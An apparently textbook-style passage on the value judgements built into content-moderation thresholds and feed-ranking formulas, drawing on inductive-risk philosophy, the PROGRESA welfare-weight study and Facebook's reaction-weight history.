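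A platform that removes a post in effect accepts the hypothesis that the post is harmful. At a harm probability of 0.20, a platform that considers missing a harmful post nine times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one would remove the fasting challenge. A platform that considers a miss only three times as bad would leave the challenge up.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. The same probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children, so no single verdict can suit both. In moderation, engineers following Jeffrey's view would report that the challenge has a harm probability of 0.20. A children's service could then act at a threshold of 0.02, and an adult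 could set a filter at 0.5.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.20 has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.20. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

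Scientists also have to express their results in a form that others can use. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues, partly from this requirement, that scientists who advise policy-makers cannot avoid value judgements. A moderation engineer is in a similar position if reviewers want posts sorted into low, medium and high risk, because someone has to decide where "high" begins.

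In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. She argues that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they choose a method, classify their data or interpret the results, because mistakes at those stages can also cause harm. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting a doubtful slide as cancer reduces the risk of overlooking a danger to the public, but it raises the risk of regulating a chemical too strictly.

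Annotators also face doubtful cases. Suppose they label 1,000 similar posts about fasting, of which 100 are clearly harmful, 100 are borderline and 800 are clearly harmless. If they must mark borderline posts as harmful, 20% of the posts get that label. If they must give authors the benefit of the doubt, 10% do. A classifier that cannot tell these posts apart would give them all a score of 0.20 under the first rule and 0.10 under the second. Each score would be perfectly calibrated to its own labels, but a platform that removes posts scoring above 0.125 would remove all 1,000 under the first rule and none under the second.

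Jeffrey's division of labour therefore helps with the final threshold, but the probability engineers pass on may already include a judgement about errors. Defenders of value-neutral risk assessment would try to keep that judgement out by having annotators record their doubts. If each borderline post counted as half harmful, the score would be 0.15. This is an improvement, but someone still has to choose which posts to sample and what annotators should count as harm.

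### Reading a weight back from decisions

The penalty weight, λ, is the most obvious value judgement in the formula, since a small change in it can reorder a feed. If a platform keeps λ secret, outsiders can try to infer it from the order of the posts. If the recovery story comes first, the fasting challenge second and the recipe third, for example, λ must be between 0.67 and 1.05. But this inference depends on the other numbers being accurate. If the challenge is worth 0.42 to the user instead of 0.50, the story outranks it at any λ above 0.13, so a platform that gives harm much less weight could have produced the same feed.

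Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method for handling this problem in public policy. They wanted to know whether a programme puts some people first because those people benefit more or because it favours them. In simplified form, their model is:

priority = welfare weight × benefit

The benefit combines effects on several outcomes, such as health and consumption. The researchers estimate it from an experiment and then find the weights that best reproduce the programme's ranking. Suppose a programme gives two groups equal priority, but members of one gain 15 units each and members of the other gain 10. The implied welfare weight of the group that gains more is two-thirds that of the other group.

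The researchers applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households if their members attended school or saw a doctor regularly. The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join early, so the researchers could estimate how much different households gained. PROGRESA ranked indigenous households 47% higher than others, but these households also benefited much more. Once the researchers allowed for this, the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households than for others.

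Perhaps nobody intended that result. PROGRESA's score was designed to predict whether a household was poor, using facts such as its housing and its members' occupations. An implied weight therefore describes a decision, not the motives of the people who made it. Those people may also have been wrong about who would benefit. If an analyst leaves race out of the model, a racially biased ranking can look like a preference about income.

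The method also assumes that any outcome the analyst leaves out has no value, and its estimates can be imprecise. For PROGRESA, the best estimate of the value of preventing a child's sick day was negative, though the data were also consistent with a small positive value. To apply the method to a feed, researchers would need random variation in what people see, including posts that the platform normally hides, and outsiders can rarely arrange that.

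### Adding up gains and losses

Most ranking formulas treat users one at a time, but a platform evaluating a policy for all its users has to combine the results. Suppose the platform will show 100 users either the fasting challenge or the recipe, and the challenge would hurt ten of them.

| | Fasting challenge | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 users it would not hurt | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Each of the 10 users it would hurt | −0.50 | 0.30 |
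| Sum over all users | 40 | 30 |
| Worst-off user | −0.50 | 0.30 |

A platform that maximizes the sum picks the challenge, while one that follows the maximin rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, picks the recipe. Many people find it unfair to let 10 users relapse so that 90 can have a slightly better video, and the sum does not measure that unfairness.

Maximin has a serious weakness of its own. If a third option left all 100 users at −0.49, maximin would rank it above the challenge because the worst-off user would gain 0.01, even though 90 people would lose their enjoyment for only that small gain. Jeffrey makes a related complaint about minimax, a rule for decisions under uncertainty that guards against the worst case. He thinks it suits some decisions but is too pessimistic as a general policy.

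A compromise is to give the users at risk a larger welfare weight, w. The challenge then scores 45 − 5w and the recipe 27 + 3w, so the recipe scores higher if w is above 2.25. The platform still has to choose w, and a small change near 2.25 can reverse the decision.

The result also depends on whether the platform applies the rule before or after the outcomes are known. If nobody can tell in advance which ten users the challenge would hurt, every user has the same expected value of 0.40 from it and 0.30 from the recipe. Under maximin, the platform would choose the challenge if it compared these expected values, but the recipe if it compared the actual outcomes. All these calculations also assume that a gain of 0.50 means as much to one person as to another, which is hard to establish from clicks.

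### A term or a constraint

Some claims may be too important to weigh against others in a sum. Suppose a user has muted the word "fasting", and the platform subtracts 0.30 from the score of any fasting video. A fasting video that scored above 0.60 before the penalty would still outrank a recipe worth 0.30. If the platform treats the mute as a constraint instead, it excludes every fasting video, whatever its score.

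A constraint protects the user's decision, but too many constraints can leave a platform with no acceptable option. Sen's theorem shows that even two people's rights can conflict with what everyone prefers. Deciding which claims should be protected by constraints is a value judgement, and it can matter more than the choice of any weight.

### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook made several of these judgements and later revised them. In late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less, and the company decided to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article based on internal documents, that staff had little more than a month to set the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to predict how many more posts people would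 write if they received extra likes or comments.

Under the resulting formula, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned 5, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Interactions between strangers earned 0.3 times as much. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" would have qualified, while "Thinking of you" would not. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society told CNN that Facebook was trying to capture something very hard to reduce to a metric. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the measure had poor validity.

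The weights also had to serve two aims. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that the change would improve people's well-being and might reduce the time they spent on Facebook. Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that the company also wanted to stop the decline in comments and other engagement.

Before the launch, an employee asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would favour controversial posts. It could, because a 10% chance of an angry reaction added 0.5 points to a post's score, while a 30% chance of a like added only 0.3. Data scientists later warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

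Staff also found that "angry" and "haha" reactions were more common on misinformation and toxic posts. In early 2020 Facebook lowered the weight of all the reactions but kept the weights equal, partly because some employees were wary of judging one emotion against another. Equal weights were also a value judgement, because they counted anger as much as love. That September the company approved weights of 2 for "love" and "care", 1 for "haha", "wow" and "sad", and 0 for "angry", down from 1.5. Metz reports that staff had consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 for "angry" would be more "externally defendable".

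In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from as much as 30 to 1.5 but kept a high weight for comments. Arvind Narayanan suggests in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that this may have backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. A judgement about how much one kind of interaction should count can therefore change the effect of all the others.

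According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change to how the formula treated reshares, but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. In effect, the company treated engagement as the constraint and reduced harm only as far as that allowed.

### Do formulas reveal value judgements or hide them?

One side in the main dispute about these methods holds that formulas make value judgements easier to challenge. Because someone had written the number down, the Facebook employee could ask why a reaction was worth five likes. If managers had just told engineers to promote meaningful posts, the engineers would have made similar trade-offs without giving colleagues a figure to question. Rudner thought scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements. Björkegren and colleagues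 hope their method will move debate from who should receive a benefit to which outcomes and people matter most.

Critics reply that formulas hide value judgements in parameters that look technical. The public learned about Facebook's weights more than three years after the company set them, and only because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the documents. Publication solves only part of the problem. Narayanan notes that when Twitter released its weights in 2023, it left out the trained models and, for most kinds of policy violation, the code used to train its classifiers. Readers could see how much a predicted report counted but not how Twitter decided that a post was abusive. Published code also doesn't show which harms nobody measured, and the formula gives those harms no weight.

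A deeper objection is that some values have no common scale. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test. Suppose a reader thinks a moving recovery story is neither better nor worse than a very funny video. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly funnier video would be better than the story. But the reader may still think the funnier video is neither better nor worse. Single numbers cannot represent this judgement, because if neither of two numbers is higher, they are equal, and any increase to one makes it higher.

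Mathematics can represent such cases if the designer gives up the single number. Suppose people think any λ from 0.5 to 2 is reasonable, and the system ranks one post above another only if it scores higher at every λ in that range. The recovery story then ranks above the recipe, but neither the story nor the fasting challenge ranks above the other. Adding 0.01 to the challenge's value would not change this, so the comparison passes Raz's test.

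A formula therefore doesn't have to treat every choice as having a correct answer. But the feed still has to put one post on top, so someone has to decide how to settle the undecided cases. The worry about hidden judgements is harder to answer, because a company can publish every weight without disclosing its definitions of harm, its training labels or the options it rejected.

### Who sets the numbers

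Companies have the data and can test changes quickly, but they also profit from engagement. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users and trained a model to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". According to Narayanan, the first version suppressed objectionable posts but led people to open the app less often, so the company used a weaker version. Facebook thus decided how much users' judgements about what was bad should count.

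Regulators can act for people who don't use a platform and can require companies to disclose their numbers. They are a riskier choice for setting the weights on lawful political posts, because a government could set those weights in its own favour. Individual users can choose λ only for harm to themselves.

Surveys of public opinion can support some of a policy's weights and challenge others. Björkegren and colleagues asked 315 Mexican residents in 2021 how they would distribute aid. Their answers implied welfare weights similar to PROGRESA's, but the residents put more value on children's health and schooling. On average, they valued preventing one child's sick day at about a third of a day's consumption. However, survey respondents usually answer without hearing other people's reasons.

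The choice of participants also affects the answer. Stray and colleagues drew up their list of values for recommenders with help from a workshop of about 40 people. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost all the participants were based in the United States. The researchers tried to make up for this by adding ideas from African philosophy and other traditions, but reading about those traditions is a weak substitute for asking people who belong to them.

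*Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon, Michelle Lam and colleagues, makes the choice of annotators part of the classifier. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. A moderator chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system fills it with matching annotators and predicts their verdict.

Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group in which 20% consider a comment toxic, and the rest belong to a group in which 80% do. Overall, 32% consider it toxic, so a majority vote leaves it up. A jury of twelve with seven members from the smaller group would include, on average, 6.6 people who consider it toxic, a narrow majority. In a field test, moderators chose diverse juries that changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

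The method makes clear whose judgement counts, which an ordinary majority vote conceals. But the moderator still has to justify the jury's make-up, and the jurors are only statistical predictions of real people, so their judgements cannot change in response to an argument.

In December 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Participants read background material, talked in small groups and asked experts questions. This gave them a better chance to form a considered view than a survey would have, but Meta chose the topic and was free to ignore their advice.
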